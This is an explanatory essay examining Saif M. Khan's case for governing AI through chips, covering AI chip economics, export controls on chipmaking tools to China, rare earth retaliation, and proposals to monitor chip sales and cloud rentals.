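# Saif M. Khan's argument that computing hardware is a lever for governing AI

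## Khan's argument and why frontier AI needs leading-edge chips

Saif M. Khan, a US policy researcher and former official, has argued since 2019 that computing hardware gives governments a lever for governing artificial intelligence. Modern AI needs enormous amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Khan argues that this compute depends on advanced chips, and that the United States and a few allied democracies can influence who builds advanced AI and how people use it because they control the supply of those chips. His papers are early contributions to compute governance, the use of rules on chips, data centers and cloud computing to steer how AI is developed and used.

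Khan has two physics degrees from Wayne State University and a law degree from Ohio State, and he worked as a technology lawyer at Hewlett-Packard and other companies, according to ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory where he was later a visiting professor. He wrote his best-known papers as a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He is now a fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. His earlier government posts, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*, include director for technology and national security at the White House National Security Council, senior adviser to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and counselor to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department writes the US export rules for chips.

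### The argument as a chain

Khan and Alexander Mann wrote in CSET's *AI Chips* (2020) that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for government control, which leaves hardware. Anyone can copy a program and send it abroad in minutes, but chips have to be manufactured and shipped. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), Khan wrote that an item is hard for a buyer to replace when it is tangible, difficult to copy and expensive, when producing it takes engineers' unwritten know-how, and when only a few firms supply it.

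Khan then claims that frontier AI needs leading-edge AI chips in particular. An AI chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), is specialized for AI calculations. It is leading-edge if it is made with the newest manufacturing process in mass production, or one close to it. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing a node and names it in nanometers (nm). A smaller number means denser and more efficient transistors, the microscopic switches that perform a chip's calculations. When Khan wrote, the newest node was 5 nm.

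These chips are designed, fabricated and then packaged, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes. Fabrication takes place in factories called fabs, which depend on chipmaking tools from a small number of companies. Lithography tools, which use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon, matter most to Khan. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and argon fluoride (ArF) immersion tools come next. Khan calls such inputs chokepoints because advanced chip production needs them and only a few firms in the United States and allied countries supply them.

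Khan infers from this that export controls can provide leverage. These are legal rules that require a government license to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. He wanted a presumption of denial for chipmaking tools bound for Chinese fabs, meaning that officials would refuse applications unless there was a special reason to approve them. China would then have to keep importing its advanced chips. For the chips themselves, he proposed end-use and end-user controls, which block sales for particular purposes (designing nuclear weapons, for instance) or to particular buyers (the military) but allow ordinary commercial sales. The United States can also use a foreign direct product rule to control goods made abroad with US technology.

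Khan's 2020 report with Mann is a long defense of the claim that frontier AI needs leading-edge chips. The rest of his argument depends on this claim, because a seller has leverage only over a buyer who cannot do without the goods.

### Why AI chips outrun ordinary processors

Training a neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another's results. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, does calculations mostly in sequence, while an AI chip does many in parallel. An AI chip also uses less precise numbers, which work well for AI algorithms and require fewer transistors per calculation. Designers speed up access to memory, in some cases by storing a whole AI algorithm on a single chip. Specialized programming languages translate AI code efficiently into instructions for the chip. This specialization makes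 AI chips slow and inefficient at other work.

Specialized chips were a poor investment for most of the industry's history. From the 1960s to the 2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. A company that spent heavily on a specialized chip could expect new mass-market CPUs to overtake it before sales had recovered the money. As transistors shrank to a few atoms in width, each further step became harder and more expensive, and the doublings slowed. A specialized design now keeps its advantage for longer, and demand for AI has made the market large enough to pay for it. Unlike CPU improvements during the best decades of Moore's Law, GPU improvements have generally brought higher prices and greater energy use, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) documents.

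Khan and Mann estimated the advantage of AI chips over CPUs at tens to thousands of times, and equated a thousandfold advantage with 26 years of CPU improvement. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so their figure implies one doubling every 2.6 years. That is slower than the classic Moore's Law pace of one doubling every two years, at which the same gain would have taken 20 years. The thousandfold figure is also a favorable case. A tenfold advantage is a little over three doublings, or between eight and nine years of improvement at the slower pace.

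The comparison explains why nobody trains a large model on CPUs, but not why a developer needs this year's AI chip instead of one from several years ago. Khan and Mann explain that need by the electricity that chips use.

### What older chips cost

An older AI chip has larger transistors, which switch more slowly and use more energy for each calculation. The chip's purchase price accounts for a modest part of the difference in cost. The report estimates that a fab charges $331 for a chip at the 16/12 nm node, $233 for an equivalent at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm, figures reproduced in CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*. The 5 nm chip costs slightly more than the 7 nm one but uses 30% less power at the same speed. The electricity savings build up over years of continuous operation and become very large across several nodes. According to *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan,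 2020), new manufacturing gives at least a tenfold advantage over a chip's typical three-year life. Specialization multiplies that by another 10 to 1,000, for a combined range of 100 to 10,000.

The 2021 paper broke down the manufacturing part of this for officials deciding how many older chip generations a control should cover. A control at "≤28 nm", for example, covers 28 nm and every newer node, and officials need to know how much more computing costs on the best chips it doesn't cover. The last column below applies Khan's multiples to a computation that costs $10 million on 5 nm chips.

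| Nodes under control | Cost just outside the control, relative to 5 nm | Cost of the $10 million computation |
|---|---|---|
| ≤45 nm | 25 times | $250 million |
| ≤28 nm | 13 times | $130 million |
| ≤16 nm | 5 times | $50 million |
| ≤5 nm | under 2 times | under $20 million |

These numbers support the claim that leading-edge chips are necessary in an economic sense. Old chips can perform the same calculations as new ones, and a government that badly wanted one particular model could pay $250 million for a $10 million computation. But it could hardly pay 25 times as much for every experiment before a successful model and every use of the model by millions of people. Khan and Mann themselves wrote that these chips are essential for cost-effective AI at scale, although elsewhere they called frontier development without state-of-the-art chips "virtually impossible".

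The bottom row is a problem for the argument. A developer confined to 7 nm chips pays less than double, which a rich company or a determined state can afford. Khan acknowledged this, writing that a ≤5 nm threshold would have a muted impact. His figures also suggest, though he does not claim this there, that once a country can make 7 nm chips, the number of chips it can obtain may matter more than their node.

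But the node also affects how many chips a fab can cut from each wafer, or silicon disc. Dividing the report's price per wafer by its price per chip gives about 71 chips per wafer at 5 nm and 40 at 7 nm. A fab at 7 nm would therefore have to process nearly twice as many wafers to make the same number of chips, and would need far more of the chipmaking tools that Khan wanted to control.

Later engineering work points the same way on the size of the penalty. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, carried *Defying Moore*, a study that separates the benefit of smaller transistors from the benefit of better design. Its model divides an AI workload into parts limited by memory bandwidth, by calculation and by delay:

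$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{\frac{r_{bw}}{s_{bw}} + \frac{r_c}{s_c} + \frac{r_l}{s_l}}$$

Each *r* is the share of the work in one of those parts, and each *s* is how much faster that part runs on the newer node. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up calculation 14.5 times but does not increase memory bandwidth. A language model in which calculation is 64% of the work, delay 10% and memory 26% therefore runs only 2.9 times faster. Even with infinitely fast transistors, the speedup could not exceed 3.8 times, because the memory part would take as long as before. Going from 7 nm to 3 nm gives a speedup of about 1.45 times.

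The same study presents a specialized 12 nm design that outperforms Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and 5 nm H100 in modeling and simulation. The design would still need a fab, software and customers. The narrower claim, that a newer node alone improves performance less than its name suggests, has better support because the model's predictions came close to the measured differences between two existing Nvidia chips on most of the workloads tested.

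### The premise in 2025 and 2026

The broad version of Khan's premise, that frontier AI needs vast numbers of AI chips, has held up very well. Khan noted in 2020 that computation made up nearly 30% of OpenAI's costs in 2017. Chips and computing time now account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies that break down their spending, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Systems with more than 10,000 AI chips were rare in 2019. By March 2025, Colossus, a supercomputer owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had 200,000. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the cost of Colossus's hardware at about $7 billion. Khan and Mann had put the cost of training a leading model at $100 million.

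Money no longer guarantees a supply of chips, either. Chip production became a binding constraint on new compute in 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In earlier years, electricity for data centers was more often the limit. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and its 3 nm lines, which produce the most advanced ones, have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. In this market, a buyer who loses access to one supplier cannot simply turn to another, a condition Khan's argument requires.

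The evidence is weaker for the narrower claim that frontier AI needs the newest chips. If older chips quickly became unaffordable to run, their rental prices should collapse, but CNAS cites market data showing that the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, rents for more in 2026 than it did several years ago. Meta has also extended the planned life of some older data centers because it cannot get new servers fast enough. Scarcity explains both facts, but neither would be possible if the older hardware were nearly useless. Developers do eventually stop training frontier models on older chips. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. This fits the claim that chips several years behind are inadequate for frontier AI much better than the claim that chips one node behind are.

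The AI computing capacity that chip designers add each quarter has grown roughly 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that longer trend still holds, better chips and more chips contribute about equally to the growth in capacity added. Smaller transistors account for only part of the improvement per chip, since better designs and lower precision have also contributed. Epoch AI judges that the gains from lower precision are nearly exhausted, now that common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so future improvement may depend more on smaller transistors.

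The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory packaged beside the processor. Three companies make most of it, and Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. Ranking chips by node doesn't account for memory, and a country with adequate transistors could still lack the memory to use them fully.

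Some officials have also shifted their focus from how advanced chips are to their quantity. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who advised the Commerce Secretary from 2023 to 2025, argues in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that export rules should protect America's lead in total compute, whereas current rules try to keep China's chips a generation behind.

### Do better algorithms make chips less important?

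The most common objection to the premise is that better software can replace hardware. A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as proof that new algorithms can dramatically cut the demand for chips. Some evidence supports this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that, for two generations of Meta's Llama models, the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of four to eight each year. These estimates are very uncertain, and the range for one of them runs from no gain to a tenfold gain.

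Even at the low end of that estimate, fourfold a year, better algorithms offset Khan's 13-fold cost penalty for older chips in under two years and his 25-fold penalty in a little over two. A developer using old chips could therefore reach today's capabilities at today's price, but about two years later. This calculation assumes that the new algorithms spread to everyone. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that frontier companies may keep their data and methods secret, in which case developers with small budgets would catch up more slowly.

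A developer using new chips also benefits from better algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect lets more actors afford a given level of performance, while the performance effect lets every actor get more out of the compute it already has. The largest investor in compute reaches a new capability first, and by the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches it, the leader has used the same efficiency gains to move further ahead.

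Gains from better algorithms may even favor those with the most compute. By an earlier estimate, algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the sources of that gain. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements they tested this way accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one that took more compute. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they attributed 88% of the gains they could reconstruct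 (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose value depends on scale: the switch to Transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against training data.

If they are right, a developer short of chips also gets less out of the best algorithms. But the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the pattern might not hold for frontier models, which are vastly larger.

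Evidence from full-sized models supports Khan's argument more strongly at the frontier than below it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training compute explains 80% to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. With small models, the compute that two developers need for the same result can differ by a factor of as much as 61, more than the largest penalty in Khan's table. Limits on leading-edge chips therefore constrain a country trying to match the best models far more than one that can use weaker models. One of the uses Khan wants to prevent is AI-enabled surveillance, which may not require a frontier model. Where it does not, control over leading-edge chips gives much weaker leverage.

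## Using chipmaking tools to keep China dependent on imported chips

Khan's second premise is that China cannot make leading-edge chips without imported chipmaking tools, which a few allied countries could refuse to sell. Between 2019 and 2021, he used that premise to develop a policy of withholding the tools while continuing to sell China the chips.

### Few toolmakers and fewer advanced chipmakers

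Companies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held more than 90% of the world market for chipmaking tools when Khan wrote *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), a memo for CSET. Six firms held 78%. Lithography was even more concentrated. Only the Dutch company ASML made EUV tools, which cost more than $100 million each, and only ASML and Japan's Nikon made ArF immersion tools.

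The number of chipmakers had shrunk too. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a Brookings Institution paper, Khan and Flynn (2020) counted 94 companies able to make chips at 180 nm or below, a node that reached mass production in 1999. Twelve could make them at 16 nm and three (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) at 5 nm. China had 19 of the 94, one of the twelve and none of the three. The count includes planned capacity, such as Intel's 5 nm production.

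Rising costs explain the decline. A leading-edge fab cost more than $10 billion in 2020, and a company needs enormous sales to recover that cost. Tools account for most of it, as much as 80% by one estimate that Khan and Flynn cite and 57% by another. China's subsidies paid for fabs that bought these tools abroad. Of the first $12.7 billion that one state fund spent, 65% went to fabs and only 8% to toolmaking and materials. China's toolmakers accounted for about 2% of world tool production.

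### How denial was meant to work

The exporting countries would first refuse licenses for advanced tools to stop Chinese companies from opening new advanced production lines. Existing lines would decline more slowly as toolmakers stopped repairing their machines. Khan and Flynn assumed that Chinese fabs could not maintain the machines by themselves for long. They pointed to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that was starting up a $6 billion fab in 2018 when the United States cut it off from American exports. American and Dutch toolmakers withdrew their support staff, and the company halted operations.

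China would then have to buy its advanced chips from companies based in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, and those governments could apply end-use and end-user controls to the sales.

Khan and Flynn warned against broad limits on chip sales to China before the controls on chipmaking tools had worked, because Chinese buyers would turn to domestic fabs and give them the customers they needed. Their plan included continued chip sales to keep those fabs weak.

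Khan draws a historical parallel with the Soviet Union, which the CIA estimated in 1986 was eight to nine years behind in chips and would have been a decade further behind without Western technology. The estimate also suggests that export controls are hard to enforce, since the Soviets had obtained more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, enough for 24 fabs.

### From an open question to a policy of denial

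The 2019 memo identified lithography as the main chokepoint. The secondary chokepoints were deposition tools, which add thin layers of material to a wafer; etching tools, which remove material; and process control tools, which check the results. Khan wrote that coordinated controls could keep China dependent on imported chips. He also warned that toolmakers would lose revenue, at least for a while, and might move operations to countries without controls, and that China might retaliate. The memo left the policy question open, and Khan promised a later report on these effects.

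Four months later, Khan and Flynn recommended that governments stop granting licenses to export lithography tools for 45 nm and below to China. Exporting them already required a license, but governments typically granted one. The Dutch government had recently declined to renew ASML's license to ship an EUV tool to China. Khan and Flynn praised that decision and wanted immersion tools treated the same way.

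The January 2021 brief turned the recommendation into a set of options. Option 1 covers the tools themselves, in three versions:

- Option 1A controls lithography only. It is precise, because each type of lithography tool serves a particular range of nodes, and a fab without the right one has no use for the other machines on the line. But it depends entirely on the Netherlands and Japan.
- Option 1B is for the case in which the Dutch refuse. The United States and Japan, with other partners where necessary, would control etching, inspection and other tools. Khan expected this to work for a shorter time, since China's toolmakers had better prospects there than in lithography.
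- Option 1C controls all of these tools. The United States would then share the commercial sacrifice it was requesting from its allies, and China would have to replace many machines at once instead of concentrating its money on lithography.

Option 2 adds photomasks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that receive it. Fabs use up photoresists continually, so a cutoff would hurt existing production lines much sooner than a ban on new machines would. Option 3 would stop American companies from adapting their chip design software to Chinese fabs' manufacturing processes. American firms held 96% of the market for this software.

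The last two options are fallbacks in case Chinese fabs kept advancing. Option 4 would deny Chinese chip designers the software and licensed designs they use. Option 5 would withhold the technical files that describe a leading fab's process, which Chinese software companies need to develop rival design tools. Khan was wary of option 4 because it could reduce American firms' revenue and Chinese companies could pirate the software.

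Khan also had to choose a threshold. The table gives his projections for a control on all fabs in China. He assumed that toolmakers would lose two years of gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of the goods).

| Nodes under control | Chinese spending on affected tools, 2021 | Toolmakers' lost gross margin | Khan's view of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≤45 nm | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion | Moderate in the near term |
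| ≤28 nm | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion | High in at least the near term |
| ≤16 nm | $1.1 billion | $0.9 billion | High in the medium or long term |
| ≤5 nm | None | Minimal | High in the long term, but with little effect on capacity |

Khan called restricting tools for making chips at ≤45 nm the boldest choice, but thought a threshold of ≤28 nm or ≤16 nm would stay effective longer. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, already owned many machines for 40 nm production. At 16 nm, China had very little capacity and no comprehensive effort to build its own tools, and foreign toolmakers had few sales to lose.

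Khan argued that governments should control a tool only if every producing country joined and China could not make the tool itself. If the United States acted alone, Chinese buyers would turn to other suppliers, just as foreign companies had taken the customers that American satellite firms could no longer serve. He proposed a new forum of seven producers (the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom), because the existing arrangement had 42 members, including Russia. He also wanted public research money to make up for the companies' losses, partly to win over American allies.

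### What the Brookings projection measures

Khan and Flynn estimated how much a ≤45 nm control would reduce China's share of world chip production if Chinese companies lost all their capacity at 45 nm and below. Measured in wafers processed per month, the companies' share would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%. Measured in transistors, which gives more weight to advanced production, it would fall from 3.0% to 0.2%.

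If total world capacity stays the same, the control would cut China's share of wafer capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, a loss of 30%. But its share of transistor capacity would fall from 3.0% to 0.2%, a loss of 93%, because the lost wafers carry almost all of its transistors. China would be left with a large industry that makes older kinds of chips.

The projection has no date, because it describes the situation after China's imported machines have worn out. Its starting point is also too high, because Khan and Flynn had to assume that each fab ran entirely at its most advanced node, and their data included capacity that companies had only planned, such as much of SMIC's 14 nm production. If governments continued to supply foreign-owned fabs in China, the transistor share of all fabs in the country would fall only from 6.1% to 3.3%.

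### Would toolmakers lose much?

According to the 2019 memo, China provided between 15% and 30% of the revenue of each of the six leading toolmakers. Khan nevertheless argued that they would lose little in the long run, because the world would need the same number of chips wherever they were made. If China built fewer fabs, other countries would build more and buy the tools. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, made the same point in January 2020, after the Dutch decision on EUV.

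The argument works for purchases driven by demand for chips but is weaker for those driven by subsidies. By late 2018 China was importing more American chipmaking tools than Taiwan was, even though Taiwan had more fab capacity. Khan counted the loss of these extra sales as temporary, but if Beijing would have kept paying for them, sales to fabs elsewhere would not replace them.

Later sales cannot settle the question, because the toolmakers never stopped selling to China. China accounted for about 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), compared with 15% in Khan's memo. David Feith, a former White House technology official, told the US Senate in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that China still buys enormous volumes of equipment from Japanese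 and Dutch suppliers, and from American firms that export from offshore sites. Feith wants tighter controls and regards these sales as the main gap in the existing ones. ASML lost its most advanced sales to China but kept much of the rest, which is a far milder test than the one Khan had in mind.

### Chinese chipmaking up to 2026

In 2019 Khan forecast that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. He also wrote that without foreign tools, Chinese fabs would eventually be unable to make chips more advanced than 90 nm. In 2020 he and Flynn wrote that the Dutch ban on EUV would by itself hold China at 7 nm for the foreseeable future.

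SMIC has since made 7 nm chips and somewhat more advanced ones, but it used imported immersion tools, so these chips don't refute the 90 nm forecast. Immersion tools print features of about 28 nm in one exposure, and a fab can reach 7 nm by multipatterning, which builds up a single layer of the chip in several passes. Khan knew this was possible, since TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips with immersion tools.

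Khan had also explained why SMIC could keep buying chipmaking tools. In December 2020 the US government put SMIC on the Entity List, its export blacklist, with a presumption of denial for tools "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. Nearly all the American tools used at 10 nm or below also work at 14 nm, so they were reviewed case by case, which usually led to approval. The US tightened its rules in October 2022, but by Feith's account large sales continue. The 90 nm forecast was never tested because it assumed a cutoff that didn't happen. The Netherlands did keep EUV tools out of China, as the 7 nm forecast assumed, and that forecast was nearly right.

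China's own machines are a better test of Khan's forecasting. The Straits Times reported in July 2026, citing a single source, that a state-backed group in Shanghai has begun producing immersion tools. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) puts output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers. ASML produces 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The Chinese machines also lag behind ASML's technically, according to Evertiq's *Kina inleder serieproduktion av egen DUV-litografiutrustning* (2026).

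Production has still come sooner than some analysts expected. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast commercial-scale Chinese immersion tools for the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Five machines a year may not count as commercial scale, and a delivered machine still has to work reliably in a fab. China announced an ArF tool several years ago, but Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, has not heard of anyone using it in mass production, as Jo reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026).

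Khan's forecast about a competitive industry runs to the end of 2029 and has held so far. But China only needs enough machines for its own fabs, not machines that can win customers from ASML, and even mediocre immersion tools would take it well past 90 nm. Khan chose that figure because a Chinese company, SMEE, was then developing a 90 nm tool. By 2021 he was reporting SMEE's plans for a 28 nm immersion tool, which he expected to process wafers at less than a third of the speed of the leading machines. If the new tools work in production, his prediction of a 90 nm limit was wrong, and even a complete cutoff would not have kept China there for long.

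China has moved faster in other kinds of equipment, as Khan expected. James says Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition. That is a modest achievement, because KLA mainly sells inspection equipment.

Khan's forecasts look strongest on EUV lithography. In 2021 he wrote that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV tools and might never succeed. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has confirmed that China is working on them, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). In October 2026, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex unveiled a light source that it says uses 90% Chinese components. It produces 15 watts, far below what commercial chipmaking requires, and is three to five years from mass production, as Li reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026).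 A light source is only one part of a lithography machine. China also has a prototype of a whole EUV machine, but it had made no chips by August 2026. ASML took ten years to go from its first EUV sale to mass production, and the experts Jo interviewed doubt that China can build a viable machine within the next decade.

China's output of AI chips is also still small. Feith cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the 6.89 million for the United States. IFP and Feith both favor export controls, but even ten times the higher estimate would be less than a quarter of the American total. China therefore remains short of advanced chips, which is the condition Khan wanted to preserve. Feith credits export controls for much of this shortage, but the totals alone don't separate the effect of lacking EUV tools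 from other causes, such as scarce high-bandwidth memory.

Critics of the controls argue that denying China chipmaking tools pushes it to build its own. Khan accepted in 2021 that China might respond with more subsidies, recruitment and hacking, which is one reason he favored controlling many tools at once. Feith replies that China's drive for self-reliance does not depend on the controls, because Beijing came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions. Those examples show that China would have tried to build its own tools anyway, but not that it would have tried as hard in lithography, which received little of the early subsidy money when foreign machines were easy to buy.

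### Retaliation with raw materials

In his 2021 brief, Khan named gallium and rare earths as China's likeliest means of retaliation. He rated the gallium risk as moderate. Almost all chips use silicon, and gallium compounds are used mainly in specialized chips for defense and space. China supplied only half of the gallium the US needed, and producers elsewhere could increase output. China began restricting gallium exports in 2023, but its larger move involved rare earths.

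Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking. In 2021 China supplied 80% of US rare earth imports. After China briefly cut exports in 2010, other countries opened mines and China's share of mining fell from 97% to 71% by 2018, which Khan found somewhat reassuring. He also noted that China still processed virtually all of the world's ore, including ore mined in the US, and this turned out to matter more than its smaller share of mining.

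China imposed export controls on rare earths in April 2025 and greatly expanded them in October. The controls cover 12 of the 17 rare earth elements, along with the equipment and know-how for processing them, according to IFP's *How to Implement an Operation Warp Speed for Rare Earths* (2025), which Khan wrote with Arnab Datta, Tim Hwang and Tim Fist. They also apply to certain magnets made outside China if the controlled materials account for at least 0.1% of the value. Exports for making advanced chips and chipmaking tools need case-by-case approval. China still accounted for more than 90% of the world's rare earth processing, which gave it a chokepoint of the kind Khan had looked for in lithography. It restricted both the product and the means of making it, much as the United States does with chips.

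The threat worked at least once. Shortly before the October controls, the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. By one assessment that IFP cites, this raised the number of restricted Chinese entities from 1,400 to 20,000. According to Feith, the administration shelved the rule after China threatened retaliation. Khan picked the right material in 2021 but underestimated how much China could use it to pressure American policymakers.

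His advice on bargaining has also changed. In 2021 he suggested that the United States offer to drop its stricter export controls if China ended its chip subsidies. The 2025 report argues that national security controls should be non-negotiable, because American willingness to trade them away has encouraged China to retaliate. It recommends that Washington offer lower tariffs instead, and build up its own mineral supply with purchase guarantees, price supports, allied investment and faster mine permits. But new mines and processing plants take years to open, and until they do, the countries that make the world's chipmaking tools will depend on China for some of the materials in those tools.

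## Monitoring chips and cloud computing to govern AI

If China had to import its advanced chips, the exporting governments would still need to decide which sales to allow. Khan addressed this in the 2021 brief with what he labeled an AI governance proposal, under which sellers would report their sales of AI chips, governments would cut off buyers who misused them, and cloud companies would vet their largest customers.

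### Reports first, restrictions later

Companies that sold AI chips to countries of concern would report who bought them, which types and how many. They would also report re-exports and sales within those countries, because a chip can change hands several times. The United States already required limited reports on exports to China, Russia and Venezuela, but not on chips shipped from other countries, such as Taiwan. Khan also wanted the reports to include chips inside larger computer systems, and he suggested quarterly filing to limit paperwork.

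The reports alone would restrict nobody. Governments would act only against buyers they found to be using AI for military purposes, or developing it so unsafely or unethically that competitors might lower their own safety standards to keep up. Khan gave the example of a foreign government that launches a large AI project to find software vulnerabilities for cyberattacks on the United States and its allies, but depends on them for chips. The United States and its allies could jointly stop selling it AI chips and invest in AI for their own defense. Khan thought that slowing the attacker while helping the defenders could give the defenders an advantage.

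The example assumes that the exporting countries know about the project. Sales reports might show that a ministry's supplier had bought 10,000 chips, but not what the chips were computing. Khan's proposal doesn't explain how governments would find out, and it doesn't define unsafe development.

### Which chips the scheme covers

Khan suggested two technical cutoffs. The first is whether a chip uses non-planar transistors. In an older, planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel in the silicon. In a FinFET, the most common non-planar type, it flows through a raised fin, which gives better control over the current. TSMC adopted FinFETs at 16 nm, Samsung at 14 nm and Intel at 22 nm, a node with specifications similar to TSMC's 16 nm. A cutoff based on transistor type therefore covers comparable chips even though the companies name their nodes differently.

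The second cutoff is a level of performance that only server-grade chips, built for data centers, can reach. It narrows the set of chips more than the first cutoff does, since newer phone processors also have non-planar transistors. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of the chips produced at 7 nm or below in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

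Khan left out phone chips because training an advanced AI system takes clusters of server-grade chips. He left out CPUs because he did not expect them to overcome their disadvantage in AI work.

He also considered treating chips used for training separately from chips used for inference, which means running a trained model. Anyone who can get a trained model needs only inference chips. Researchers published many of their models, but Khan expected governments to keep security-related ones secret, so a country that wanted one would have to train its own. That reasoning looks weaker now that developers can adapt powerful published models at little cost. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. A government could likewise start its vulnerability project from a published model and need chips mainly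 to run it. Running a model at scale still takes many chips, but a control limited to training chips would not cover them.

The performance cutoff would also need regular revision. Sastry and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to training a model on many linked gaming chips, and the loss of efficiency might not deter a determined developer. They recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year.

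### Three legal routes

The countries with advanced fabs could license exports of the chips directly. Companies based in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea owned all the fabs capable of 10 nm or below, so these three governments could together control exports of every advanced AI chip, whoever designed it. Khan preferred these coordinated controls, but all three governments would have to agree to them.

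The United States could also act alone through the foreign direct product rule. Every advanced fab uses American chipmaking tools, which lets Washington demand a license when a fab in Taiwan makes a chip for a Chinese customer. Washington applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC complied. Khan called the rule the simplest and most powerful way to control AI chips. But he wanted to reserve it for major security risks on which allies would not cooperate, because it imposes American decisions on their companies and is hard to enforce abroad. Heavy use might also encourage foreign toolmakers to replace American equipment. Threatening to use the rule could be enough to bring allies into a joint system.

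The United States could also control AI chips through their designs. American companies designed all server-grade GPUs and most specialized AI training chips, with a few competitors in Britain and Israel. But under the US de minimis rule, export controls cover a foreign-made product only if it contains enough controlled American content. The threshold was 25% for many chips going to China, and the rule did not count design data once a fab had turned it into a physical chip. Design accounts for well over 25% of a chip's value across the industry, so counting it would bring many more chips under American control.

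But a Chinese company could still design its own AI chip and have TSMC make it. Khan recognized that design controls work only if Chinese firms cannot design advanced AI chips, and Huawei has since shown that they can. He proposed also banning the export of chip designs to China if it had advanced fabs but weak designers.

### Renting instead of buying

A customer who can't buy AI chips can rent time on them. Khan described a Chinese organization that sets up a shell company in the United States, buys computing from an American cloud provider and hides its identity behind proxy servers. The export controls of 2021 did not apply because no chip crosses a border. He proposed that cloud companies check the identity and plans of anyone making a very large purchase. Renting chips could also require a license if exporting them to that customer would. He did not specify how large a purchase would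 trigger the check or which legal instrument to use.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 adopted part of this idea. It called for identity checks on foreign customers who rented enough compute to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Sastry and colleagues put the price of that much compute at at least $100 million, but the figures they list imply roughly $520 million, because an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second would need about 94 million hours at $5.60 an hour. Such a threshold exempts almost every customer, but it would also have missed a military or surveillance project that cost $50 million. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and US rules did not require licenses for some chips that Chinese companies use remotely until November 2026.

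### Why civilian sales would continue

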